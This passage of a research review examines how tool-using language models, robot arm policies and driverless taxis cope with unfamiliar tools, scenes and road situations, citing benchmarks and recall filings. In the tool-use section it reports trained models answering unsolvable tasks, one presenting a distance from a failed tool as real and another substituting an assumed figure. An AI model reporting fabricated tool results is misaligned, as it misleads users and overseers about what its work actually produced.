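| Name to phone number | 6.1 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Location to name | 27.7 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Phone number to location | 11.7 | 1.1 | 14.5 |

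The imitation-trained copy hardly used the new composite tools and kept using the two-step route. It still got most answers right because that route still worked. The copy trained by reinforcement learning did use them, and with two of the three tools its average number of calls per problem fell from 2.68 to about 2.5.

Lv and colleagues present this as an advantage of reinforcement learning, but the untrained model called two of the three tools more often than either trained copy. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have preserved some of the model's existing tendency to try new tools, while imitation removed most of it. Calling tools often does not mean using them well, however, since the untrained model answered only about 29 percent of these problems correctly.

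The **reversed dependencies** test made the tools work in the opposite direction. For example, a tool that had turned a phone number into a name now turned a name into a phone number, so the model had to work out a new order of steps. The descriptions stated the new order, but both copies often followed the one from training. Each lost slightly more than half of its normal accuracy, and reinforcement learning gave almost no protection. By the end of training, both still did better than the untrained model, but halfway through, the imitation-trained copy had done worse than the untrained model, with an accuracy of 13 percent.

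This failure is harder to fix by choosing a better action at a single step, because a copy that reads each description correctly can still fail if it has learned to always take the steps in the same order.

Finally, the researchers made some tasks unsolvable by removing necessary information from the question or breaking an essential tool that had no substitute. The right response was to say that the task could not be done. With a broken tool, the untrained model refused 12.2 percent of the time and the imitation-trained copy 0.2 percent. The copy trained by reinforcement learning sometimes refused, but it too usually answered.

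The two copies failed in different ways. After one error message, the imitation-trained copy reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres as though the tool had worked. The other copy reported that the tool was unavailable, then answered with an assumed distance of 10,000 metres. Every training problem had a solution, so training never showed either copy a refusal or rewarded one. Adding examples of refusal to the imitation data fixed most of this, as a later section describes.

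To check whether the simulated tools had caused these results, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a real service for driving distances and retrained both copies. The main patterns for renamed tools, error messages and broken tools stayed the same. The study covers only one small model from 2024 and one family of tasks. Its demonstrations showed only smooth successes, so the results provide little evidence about imitation from more varied data.

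### Reading what an action does

A policy can use a new action without further training if it chooses by what actions do and not by their position in a fixed list. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, built such a policy. Their system first receives observations of each action, such as recordings of a ball bouncing off a tool from different directions. One network compresses these observations into a short list of numbers, c. A second network, f, scores how useful an action with those properties would be in the current situation. The probability of choosing action a from the available set A is

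π(a|s, A) = exp f(c_a, s) / Σ exp f(c_b, s),

where the sum runs over every action b in A. The same network f scores every action, so a new one needs no new output.

Suppose two numbers describe each of the warehouse robot's tools, one for how well it lifts and one for how well it pushes. From training on other tools, the policy has learned to score a tool at a blocked aisle as 4 × lifting + 1 × pushing. A new fork rated 1 for lifting and 0 for pushing scores 4, and an old bumper rated 0 for lifting and 1 for pushing scores 1. The policy chooses the fork with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or about 95 percent, although it never used a fork in training. If the description leaves out the fork's weight limit, the score cannot take it into account.

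Jain and colleagues tested this on four kinds of task. In the hardest, a physics puzzle called CREATE, an agent places tools to guide a ball to a goal. The puzzle has 2,111 tools, and the researchers trained the agent on about half of them. To keep it from relying on only a few, they gave it a different random selection of tools in each training run and rewarded it for varying its choices. Without the random selection, the agent did better in training but worse with new tools.

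Success fell gradually as the new tools became less like the training tools. A policy trained on tools such as cannons and trampolines could still solve some puzzles with entirely new types, such as fans and conveyor belts, but its performance dropped more. Some failures came from misjudging what a tool did, such as which way a conveyor belt moved. On one puzzle, a policy trained from scratch on the new tools needed about 3 million steps to match the existing policy, which had not been retrained.

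These results show that what a policy has learned can apply to new actions. The policy had never used the test tools, but it had learned how properties like theirs affect a moving ball. The limit depends on how far a tool's properties differ from those in training, and on whether the observations reveal the properties that matter.

Collecting the observations can take a lot of work. Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025) point out in *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* that earlier studies used 45 observations per action, and that experts often have to design the interactions by hand. Their method works with far fewer observations by comparing them across actions to find what distinguishes each one, and by training the policy on both real and artificial action descriptions.

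A language model can get the same information from a written description of a tool. Lv and colleagues' model could use tools with random codes for names because it had their descriptions. Their results show that a description alone is not enough, because the copy trained by imitation had the same descriptions and used them less.

### Writing actions as code

An agent that can write and run programs does not have to wait for a designer to add a tool. In *DynaSaur*, which Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2024) built around OpenAI's GPT-4o, every action is a piece of Python code. The agent can use existing functions or write new ones. It stores each new function with a one-line description and can later search these descriptions for up to ten functions relevant to a task.

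Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Tools made by people | Agent can write functions | Agent keeps functions from earlier tasks | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 41.8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 38.8 |
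| Yes | No | No | 35.2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 23.0 |
| No | Yes | No | 21.8 |

Writing functions added 3.6 percentage points, and keeping them added another 3.0. The human-made tools, which included a web browser and a file reader, added 18.8 points. The agent could in principle have written similar tools, since its interface accepted any Python program, but GPT-4o did not replace them well enough to make up the difference.

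The ability to write code still helped when the system lacked a tool. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 22 questions that the full system answered correctly and a version without code-writing got wrong. In 12 of them, the weaker version lacked a necessary tool, and the full system wrote it.

Python makes DynaSaur's action space practically unlimited, but its learned action set consists of the programs that GPT-4o is reasonably likely to write. That set is large because GPT-4o learned from a lot of human code, and a new program can combine familiar instructions in a new way. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a later section covers the tools that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's 2026 model, wrote in an unfamiliar environment.

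### Trying actions out

An agent can also learn what a new action does by using it, which can greatly shorten the search if the agent gets feedback along the way. With 20 actions and a five-step task, an agent that learns only whether the whole plan worked may have to try all 3.2 million possible plans. If it learns after each step whether that step was right, and can try again from the same point, it needs at most 20 attempts per step, or 100 in total.

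Feedback helps only if it is informative and the agent acts on it. Lv and colleagues also tested tools that stopped working while a substitute was available. When the error message named the substitute, the copy trained by reinforcement learning averaged 89 percent accuracy, close to normal, and the imitation-trained copy averaged 57 percent. When the tool returned an empty result with no explanation, the averages were 63 and 55 percent. The imitation-trained copy had seen only working tools in its demonstrations, and it often continued with its original plan as if the failed call had succeeded.

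Trials also take time. *ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in AppWorld that have a limited number of turns and must complete tasks with applications missing from their training. An agent can run out of turns if it tries too many irrelevant tools, but an agent that has learned to avoid trials may never discover how an unfamiliar tool works. MatchTIR, an existing training method, rewards calls that match a reference solution. Agents trained with it made about a third fewer calls than agents trained with GRPO but completed fewer tasks that needed unfamiliar tools.

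Fang and colleagues found that after GRPO training, the model's internal representations grouped tool calls mainly by application. The representation of a search in a music application was therefore closer to those of other music commands than to that of a search in a shop. Their method, ToolCompass, adds a training objective that moves the representations of calls with the same function closer together and those of calls with different functions apart. An agent that has learned to search for products can then more easily use what it learned to search for songs.

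The next table compares success rates on AppWorld tasks. The three trained agents all used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The other two systems were general models given only instructions and tool descriptions.

| System | Familiar tools only (%) | At least one unfamiliar tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with MatchTIR | 75.6 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO and ToolCompass | 78.2 | 70.0 |
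| GPT-5.5 | 70.2 | 63.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.8 | 58.5 |

ToolCompass reduced the average number of unproductive trials from 12.8 to 4.1 and raised the number of useful ones from 10.5 to 12.6. Success rose by 8.9 percentage points on tasks with unfamiliar tools and by 7.3 points on tasks with familiar tools, which means that much of the benefit came from better tool use in general.

The unfamiliar tools came from new applications, but many may have shared a function, such as searching, with a tool the agent already knew. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent can use a new tool for a familiar function, but weaker evidence that it can use a tool that does something entirely new.

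### Can an algorithm find a use that nobody listed?

A philosophical argument suggests that no amount of training or trial could remove the limit completely. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base it on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an agent with goals. A step offers the chance to climb, for example, and a locked door prevents entry. Their main example is an engine block, which can drive a car, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack a coconut on one of its corners. In outline, they argue as follows:

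1. The uses of an object depend on the goals and circumstances of whoever is using it, so nobody can list them all in advance.
2. One use does not follow logically from another. The fact that an engine block can hold down papers does not imply that it can crack a coconut.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from a set of objects, properties and rules that its designers supplied, directly or indirectly.
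4. An algorithm therefore cannot discover a use that was not already implicit in what its designers supplied.

They argue that living things can do so because they maintain themselves and have needs, which make some features of the world matter to them. They conclude that computers, including those that control robots, cannot achieve general intelligence.

One objection is that text and code allow unlimited combinations. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token sequences. A finite alphabet is enough to write down any use that a person can describe, including uses nobody has thought of yet. A model can write "crack a coconut on an engine block" even if its designers never listed that action.

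Roli and colleagues accept that a computer program can produce an unlimited number of structures, like a box of LEGO bricks that never runs out. But the bricks fit together only in fixed ways. With sticky tape and a cutter, a person can join and reshape them in ways that no rulebook describes. They argue that choosing a meaningful combination then depends on the person's purposes, which the program lacks.

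Unlimited combinations alone do not answer this point. A program that printed every possible text would eventually print the solution to the coconut problem, but it would have no way to tell the solution from the nonsense. The reply does show that an algorithm can produce a use that was never listed, but it leaves open whether the algorithm can recognise a good one.

In many cases, a system can find new uses for its existing actions by testing them. Suppose the warehouse robot tries all 3,125 five-step sequences of its original five commands, and a sensor reports whether the aisle is clear. One sequence happens to push the pallet aside with the rear bumper. The designers supplied only the commands and a test for success, and nothing in the robot's program stated or implied that a bumper could move pallets.

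This makes the move from the third step to the fourth doubtful. Roli and colleagues assume that an algorithm can find only what follows from its starting information, but a robot also receives new information from its sensors. If they replied that the new use of the bumper was implicit in the robot's commands, then everything the robot could physically do would be implicit in the same sense, and their conclusion would no longer rule out any behaviour.

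They consider a similar case, in which a robot has to open a coconut with only an engine block to help it. They grant that random movements might reveal that the block is hard and sharp, but object that the robot could not know these properties were relevant. A solution might also need several discoveries, with no sign of progress until the last, so they conclude that success would be "blind luck".

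This is a serious objection about the difficulty of the search, but it does not show that success is impossible. A reinforcement learner faces the same problem when every attempt fails and it gets no signal. Learning can improve the odds. Suppose a solution needs three discoveries, and random movement produces each one once in 100 attempts. The chance of all three is one in a million. If a model that has learned from descriptions of people cracking nuts on stones makes each discovery once in 5 attempts, the chance is one in 125. A visible crack in the shell after the second discovery would improve the odds further. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out the coconut trick if it had a general rule about breaking things on hard, sharp corners, and ordinary text contains many such rules.

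They also answer the objection that neural networks can form categories nobody gave them. In their view, a network can find patterns only among the variables in its data, and its designers still decide what counts as success. People did set the goal in every example in this section. That matters for the claim about general intelligence, which on their account includes choosing one's own goals. It matters much less for finding new actions, because their coconut robot also starts with a goal and needs only a new way to reach it.

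The claim that organisms can do something no algorithm can imitate is also unproven. Roli and colleagues support it with a theory of how living things maintain themselves, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet done laboratory tests of the basic abilities the theory describes. One of their examples is mathematical discovery, which they describe as a series of insights that no algorithm can supply. That example is weaker now that AI systems have found proofs of open problems.

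## How do robots behave when a familiar task is changed?

Researchers can change one part of a familiar task at a time, such as a bowl's position on a table or the wording of an instruction, without changing the robot arm's action space. This lets them measure how well a policy's learned actions carry over to situations missing from its demonstrations. Most recent tests use vision-language-action models.

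Engineers usually train these models in three stages. They start with a network already trained on images and text from the internet. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, which pair camera images and an instruction with the movements that followed. Finally, they fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of demonstrations of particular tasks. The last two stages are mostly behaviour cloning. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, learned from more than 900,000 demonstrations, but Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Colosseum V2* that robot data are still scarce compared with internet data. A model may therefore recognise a new object and still fail to pick it up.

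Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) introduced a newer model of the same name, intended for homes not in its training data. The model has about 3 billion parameters, and many later tests include it.

### A test that resembles the training data

For years the usual test was LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects and surroundings as the training tasks. The only difference is a slight change in the objects' starting positions. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) report in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* that the regions in which objects can appear are 2 to 5 centimetres in size. A policy that always closes its gripper at the centre of a 4-centimetre region is never more than 2 centimetres off in either direction, so it could often succeed without locating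 the object.

Zhou and colleagues made larger changes and tested OpenVLA, π0.5 and its predecessor π0, with 50 attempts per task. Models that had scored above 90 percent on the standard test scored near zero when the researchers moved objects or changed the task slightly. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38 percent of the time on one of the four groups of tasks after objects were moved, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero.

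The arm often went to where the object had been in training. In one task, it had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on empty air, and when they put alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the movement. The model could also put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but it failed when told to do both in one instruction.

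Changing an object's colour or rewording the instruction reduced performance less. Zhou and colleagues do not count this as real robustness, because a policy that replays a memorised movement does not depend on either.

### Which changes do the most damage

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The models averaged 90.6 percent success on the standard test. The table shows the ten models' average success under each change and results for two newer models from *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026).

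| What changed | Ten earlier models, average (%) | Cosmos-Policy (%) | World Pilot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 28.5 | 75.8 | 82.8 |
| Robot's starting position | 30.5 | 63.3 | 60.6 |
| Image noise and blur | 50.8 | 92.7 | 93.6 |
| Object layout | 60.9 | 82.2 | 80.5 |
| Lighting | 61.0 | 96.5 | 98.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3 | 81.7 | 87.2 |
| Background | 67.5 | 88.9 | 96.4 |

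Changes to the camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position lowered the earlier models' performance the most, although neither changes the task or moves anything on the table. When the robot starts from a different position, its usual movement no longer ends at the object. The newer models handle a moved camera much better, but they still perform worst when the starting position is unusual.

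How much performance fell depended partly on which cameras the model used. Fei and colleagues moved only the external camera, so the view from the robot's wrist camera stayed familiar. A version of OpenVLA that used both cameras succeeded 59.7 percent of the time, while a version that used only the external camera succeeded 16.8 percent.

The layout figure combines the effects of adding distracting objects and moving the target object. For several of the models, adding objects barely affected performance, but moving the target reduced it greatly. Those models could pick out the target among other objects as long as it stayed roughly where it was in the demonstrations.

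Reinforcement learning gave no visible protection. RIPT-VLA, whose training included it, scored within 3 points of the two-camera version of OpenVLA under every change.

### Reading the task from the scene

Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm. To test whether this was because the models understood language well, Fei and colleagues gave the two-camera version of OpenVLA a blank instruction. Its success rate stayed about the same on one group of tasks but fell significantly on longer tasks. When they changed both the instruction and the goal from picking up alphabet soup to picking up tomato sauce, the models' success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm usually carried out the original task.

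Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace this to how people collect demonstrations. An operator typically repeats one task many times in one scene, so the image alone reveals the instruction. If v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, Bayes' rule gives

π(a|v, ℓ) = p(ℓ|a, v) × p(a|v) / p(ℓ|v).

If a cabinet in the image always goes with "open the cabinet", then p(ℓ|a, v) and p(ℓ|v) are both 1. The right side reduces to p(a|v), a policy that needs only the image. More generally, the information that the instruction and the action share, once the image is known, has an upper limit:

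I(ℓ; a|v) ≤ H(ℓ|v).

H(ℓ|v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. It is 0 bits when each scene has one task, and about 3.3 bits when ten tasks are equally likely.

A policy that uses the instruction and one that uses only the image fit limited data of this kind equally well, just as two rules fitted the braking records. Which policy the network learns therefore depends on its inductive bias. If it learns the image-only policy, this is a form of causal confusion.

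Lian and colleagues trained a model with every instruction hidden to measure how well a policy could perform without language. The table compares this model with normally trained models.

| Test | With instructions (%) | Without instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tabletop tasks | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
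| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2 | Near 0 |

LIBERO Goal uses the same arrangement of objects for ten different tasks. Without instructions, the model scored about as well as it would by picking one of the ten tasks at random.

For SimplerEnv, Lian and colleagues trained models on two large collections of real robot recordings and tested them in a simulation that looked different. The model without instructions reached a training error of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model. They call these errors comparable, although 0.13 is about 60 percent higher. The model without instructions failed almost completely in the simulation, so its fairly low training error did not predict its performance there.

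This experiment shows that an image-only shortcut is available, but it does not show that every model takes it. The ordinary model could not have scored 97.4 percent on LIBERO Goal without using the instructions. To discourage the shortcut, Lian and colleagues added a training objective that favours actions that reveal more about the instruction than the image alone does. This raised the success rate on SimplerEnv from 55.2 to 66.5 percent without new data.

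Morgan and colleagues found that models can differ greatly in how much they use language. They trained π0.5 and a much smaller model, ACT, on 100 demonstrations of each of 28 simulated tasks, some with one arm and some with two, and ran 200 attempts per task under each change. ACT had no earlier training on images or robot data. Its success rate barely changed when the instruction was reworded, removed, or replaced with random words or another task's instruction, so ACT probably did not use the instruction.

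By contrast, π0.5 was very sensitive to wording. With two arms, its success fell relative to its normal score by 63.6 percent when the instruction was reworded, 72.2 percent when it was missing, 87.8 percent when it came from another task and 91.2 percent when it was random words. Morgan and colleagues also give a decline of 24.0 percent for rewording, which is probably in percentage points. By either measure, π0.5 used the instruction but depended heavily on the phrasing it had seen in training.

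### Which parts of a pick-up survive

Emukpere and colleagues measured the skill of grasping separately from the choice of what to grasp. A simulated arm was placed in front of an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker, and was told to grasp one of them. Over 100 attempts, the researchers recorded whether the arm held the right object at the end, whether it grasped anything, and whether it finished within 5 centimetres of the right object.

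They also varied how far the objects could move, from small regions of 4 by 6 centimetres to anywhere in a workspace of 35 by 50 centimetres. They retrained the model at each level, so its training data always had as much variety as the test. These are the results for SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters:

| Object placement | Right object grasped (%) | Any object grasped (%) | Ended near the right object (%) |
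|---|---|---|---|
| Small regions | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Medium regions | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| Large regions | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere | 2 | 12 | 4 |

When each object had its own region of the table, however large, the arm could approach the right object by learning where it usually was. When objects could be anywhere, the arm still made smooth grasping movements but aimed them at seemingly arbitrary places.

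The researchers conclude that the policies keep their manipulation skill but lose the link between instruction and object. Their results only partly support this, because the share of attempts in which the robot grasped anything also fell from 98 to 12 percent. Even with only one object on the table to choose from, SmolVLA succeeded just 15 percent of the time when that object could be anywhere, so locating it was evidently a large part of the problem.

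A second experiment better isolates how the policy chooses an object. Each object appeared in three of five small regions in training and in the other two only in testing, so the policy had seen every object and every region, but not the new pairings. Success fell from 44 percent on familiar pairings to 0 on new ones, and the share of attempts in which the arm ended near the named object fell from 100 percent to 2 percent. The rate at which it grasped any object fell less, from 57 percent to 31 percent.

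More demonstrations helped little. When objects were placed within large regions, increasing the demonstrations from 1,000 to 5,000 raised SmolVLA's success rate from 41 to 48 percent. When objects could be anywhere, increasing them from 10,000 to 100,000 left SmolVLA at 1 or 2 percent and raised π0.5 from 4 to 6 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Even 10,000 demonstrations covered the workspace densely, with more than one per object for every square centimetre if each object was the target equally often.

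The training setup may have limited the benefit of the extra data, though. The default settings draw about 3.8 million training samples, but the largest dataset contains about 5 million time steps, so training would not have covered all of it even once. For π0.5, the researchers also trained only the part of the network that produces movements.

### From simulation to real robots

To check whether their simulated results hold on hardware, Morgan and colleagues trained ACT on 60 real demonstrations of each of five tasks. They ran 20 attempts per task under normal conditions and under six changes. Simulation predicted the real success rates only moderately well, accounting for about half of their variation. It better predicted how much of the robot's normal performance would remain, with an average error of 12.3 percentage points. The hardware changes covered colours, lighting, object size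 and a missing instruction. Cameras were not moved and object positions were not randomised, so the tests provide little evidence about some of the most damaging changes in simulation.

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar failure on a real industrial arm controlled by OpenVLA, which had not been trained on the local setup. The arm moved steadily but in much the same way whatever the scene, even when the researchers copied the original recording conditions as closely as they could.

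Fine-tuning on local demonstrations does not remove the problem. *APT* (2026) reports 110 real-robot trials after fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations per task. π0.5 got significantly worse as the objects, then the containers and finally the surroundings became unfamiliar, and it sometimes grasped the wrong object. A model whose movement-producing part had its own pretraining did better at every level of unfamiliarity.

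### Where current models stand

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, ran 12 models on 270 simulated scenes, with 50 attempts at each. Some scenes were new examples of task types from the LIBERO training data. Others had new kinds of objects, layouts, instructions or task combinations.

| Model | New examples of familiar tasks (%) | New kinds of task or scene (%) |
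|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 64.1 | 45.5 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 47.2 | 14.8 |
| UniVLA | 37.2 | 5.0 |
| SimpleVLA-RL | 12.3 | 0.9 |
| Average of all 12 | 32.9 | 7.2 |

SimpleVLA-RL has a reported score of 99.1 percent on the standard LIBERO test. Model size did not explain the differences in performance, since π0.5 outperformed five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues suggest that π0.5's varied training data may be one reason it did better. In unfamiliar scenes, the hardest tasks were those that combined several skills, and nine of the 12 models never succeeded at them.

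Further training reduced the failures. Xiao and colleagues took 27 scenes that no model had solved, used 21 to build a training set with added variations, and kept six for testing. Fine-tuning π0.5 on about 5,200 demonstrations raised its average score on the six test scenes by 72.4 points. The gain was large, but they tested each of the six abilities on only one scene, and the gain for combined skills was much smaller, at 32.4 points.

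A model can also do comparatively well in an unfamiliar simulator. *RoMA* (2026) describes a model trained in many computer-generated environments, then tested with a different simulator, objects and gripper. On LIBERO-PRO, it outscored every other model that had not trained on LIBERO. It also scored highest on RoboLab-120, another unfamiliar benchmark, where π0.5 scored 28.0 percent and another model with additional reinforcement learning scored 37.3 percent.

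The strongest result from real homes comes from Figure, a humanoid robot maker. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its Helix 2.5 model without any new training. The robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed, or fold a towel and place it in a basket. The Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that an attempt failed if the robot only partly completed the task or if a person intervened for safety.

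Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 爱范儿. A version with the same design and chore demonstrations, but without pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of recorded human behaviour, succeeded 9 percent of the time. Because the two versions differed only in this pretraining, the comparison is good evidence that broad data can help robots apply learned skills in new surroundings.

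The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but Figure had already trained the model on all three chores in other places, according to 腾讯科技. The human recordings may have included these chores too. No single chore made up more than 1.9 percent of Index, but Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, so even 1 percent of that growth is about 500 hours a day. Figure's test therefore measures how well its robot does familiar chores in unfamiliar homes, and the robot still failed 44 percent of the time.

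## What does failure look like in deployed systems?

Outside researchers can't vary one condition at a time on a self-driving taxi in traffic, the way they can with a robot arm in a laboratory. Most public evidence on deployed systems comes from regulators' files, company statements and hospital audits. These usually record what a system did but seldom explain why, so a failure that looks like a gap in the training data may have another cause.

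Failures of driverless taxis are documented in unusual detail because US manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In a recall, the company usually files a description of the defect and sends new software to its fleet, without returning the cars to a workshop. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand.

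### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had already recalled its cars for similar behaviour in June. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

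The new software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made more remote help available to cars that entered one. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

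The failures recurred in the autumn, with at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to the November recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

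| Period in 2026 | Recorded entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Temporary freeway limits, better handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Freeway limits, then the June recall and software update |
| 1 October to 6 November | At least 8 | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | No freeway service; a permanent fix still in development |

The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The order cited two incidents. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day a car tried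 to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on all freeways but kept testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel. Before California reopens its freeways to Waymo, the company must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles.

The update did not eliminate the problem, since cars entered closures again three days later, on 9 November. It is unclear whether the update helped, because the public documents do not give the number of closures the cars passed correctly, and three entries among 30 closures would be a far worse record than three among 3,000.

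### Instructions from people

The other November recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

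A human driver usually keeps obeying an officer's signal to stop when a truck passes between them. A policy that acts only on the current camera image loses the signal once the truck blocks its view, so it could make the same mistake even if its training data contained thousands of visible officers. Waymo has not said whether its system failed this way. A system with memory could still fail if it discarded the instruction too early.

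The instruction was less explicit in the traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while workers remove debris or clear an accident. Hogan was confused the first time but slowed down and stayed behind the police. The Waymo car tried to pass, briefly using the shoulder, until police blocked it. Overtaking slow vehicles is a useful part of the action set for freeway driving, but it was the wrong choice here.

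Waymo's cars have also stopped, or begun to stop, for school buses and then proceeded while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). People outside the company helped identify the problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* describes a media report of an incident in Atlanta in September 2025 and a letter from Austin's school district documenting 19 more.

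Waymo had updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under review happened after the repair. The 2025 filing also mentions features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles. If one of those features caused a car to pass a school bus, the failure came from a design choice, and training on more recordings of school buses might not fix it.

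### Smoke, floodwater and dark traffic lights

Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, recalled all its vehicles in July 2026 after one drove into the scene of a fire. According to the recall report, quoted in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke* (Barmann, 2026), the car encountered heavy smoke on 20 June that hid an active emergency scene with no cones around it. The car entered, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A Zoox employee then guided it remotely, and it reversed out safely. The report attributes the event to software that may fail to detect heavy smoke, but Barmann does not describe the repair.

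The car was physically able to reverse, so its action space contained the action it needed. It may have lacked a learned response to smoke, or its designers may have required it to wait for an employee after an emergency stop, and someone watching from the street could not have told which.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a different error. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car met an impassable flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road. The defect allowed cars to slow down and then drive into the water. Better detection alone would not have been enough, since the software could detect possible flooding. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA (2026). These changes keep the cars away from flooded roads but don't teach them how to handle one.

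When a power failure turned off many traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the main problem was that Waymo's driverless cars stopped and waited. Waymo's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power failures so that they could proceed more decisively.

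These cars had encountered dark traffic signals before, but this time many more of them needed help at once. If each request takes an employee 30 seconds, ten employees can answer 20 a minute. They can normally keep up with 15 requests a minute, but at 40 the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits ten minutes for an answer. Testing one car at one dark intersection would not reveal this problem.

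### Did unfamiliar situations cause these failures?

The recall documents show that the cars entered closures, left stops too early and misjudged hazards, but not that they did so because such situations were rare in the training data. Driverless cars combine learned networks with maps, hand-written rules and priorities that engineers choose, and a fault in any of these can cause the same driving error.

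In its June report to NHTSA, Waymo attributes the May entries to software that gave too much weight to other freeway hazards, missed the construction zone, or did both. Training examples of unusual cone layouts might help if the software failed to recognise the closure, but if it recognised the closure and ranked another hazard above it, engineers may need to change the ranking. Waymo does not say which explanation applies to which car, and the report's field for the cause is blank.

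A gap in the data is still a reasonable explanation. Like the warehouse recordings, recordings of skilled drivers probably contain few examples of recovery, such as getting out of a closed lane. Closures also differ in their signs, cone spacing and lighting. Hogan blames the cars' difficulty with novel situations, but this is a journalist's interpretation, not a finding from Waymo's internal records.

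Several facts count against the explanation that the closures were unlike the training data. Freeway construction is common, and by June Waymo had at least 13 recorded failures to learn from. The cars kept entering closures even after two updates meant to fix the problem. This could mean that the new closures differed from the earlier ones, that the updates added too little data, or that the fault lay in the system's priorities. It is unclear from the published accounts whether either update involved retraining a network.

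### Comparison with human drivers

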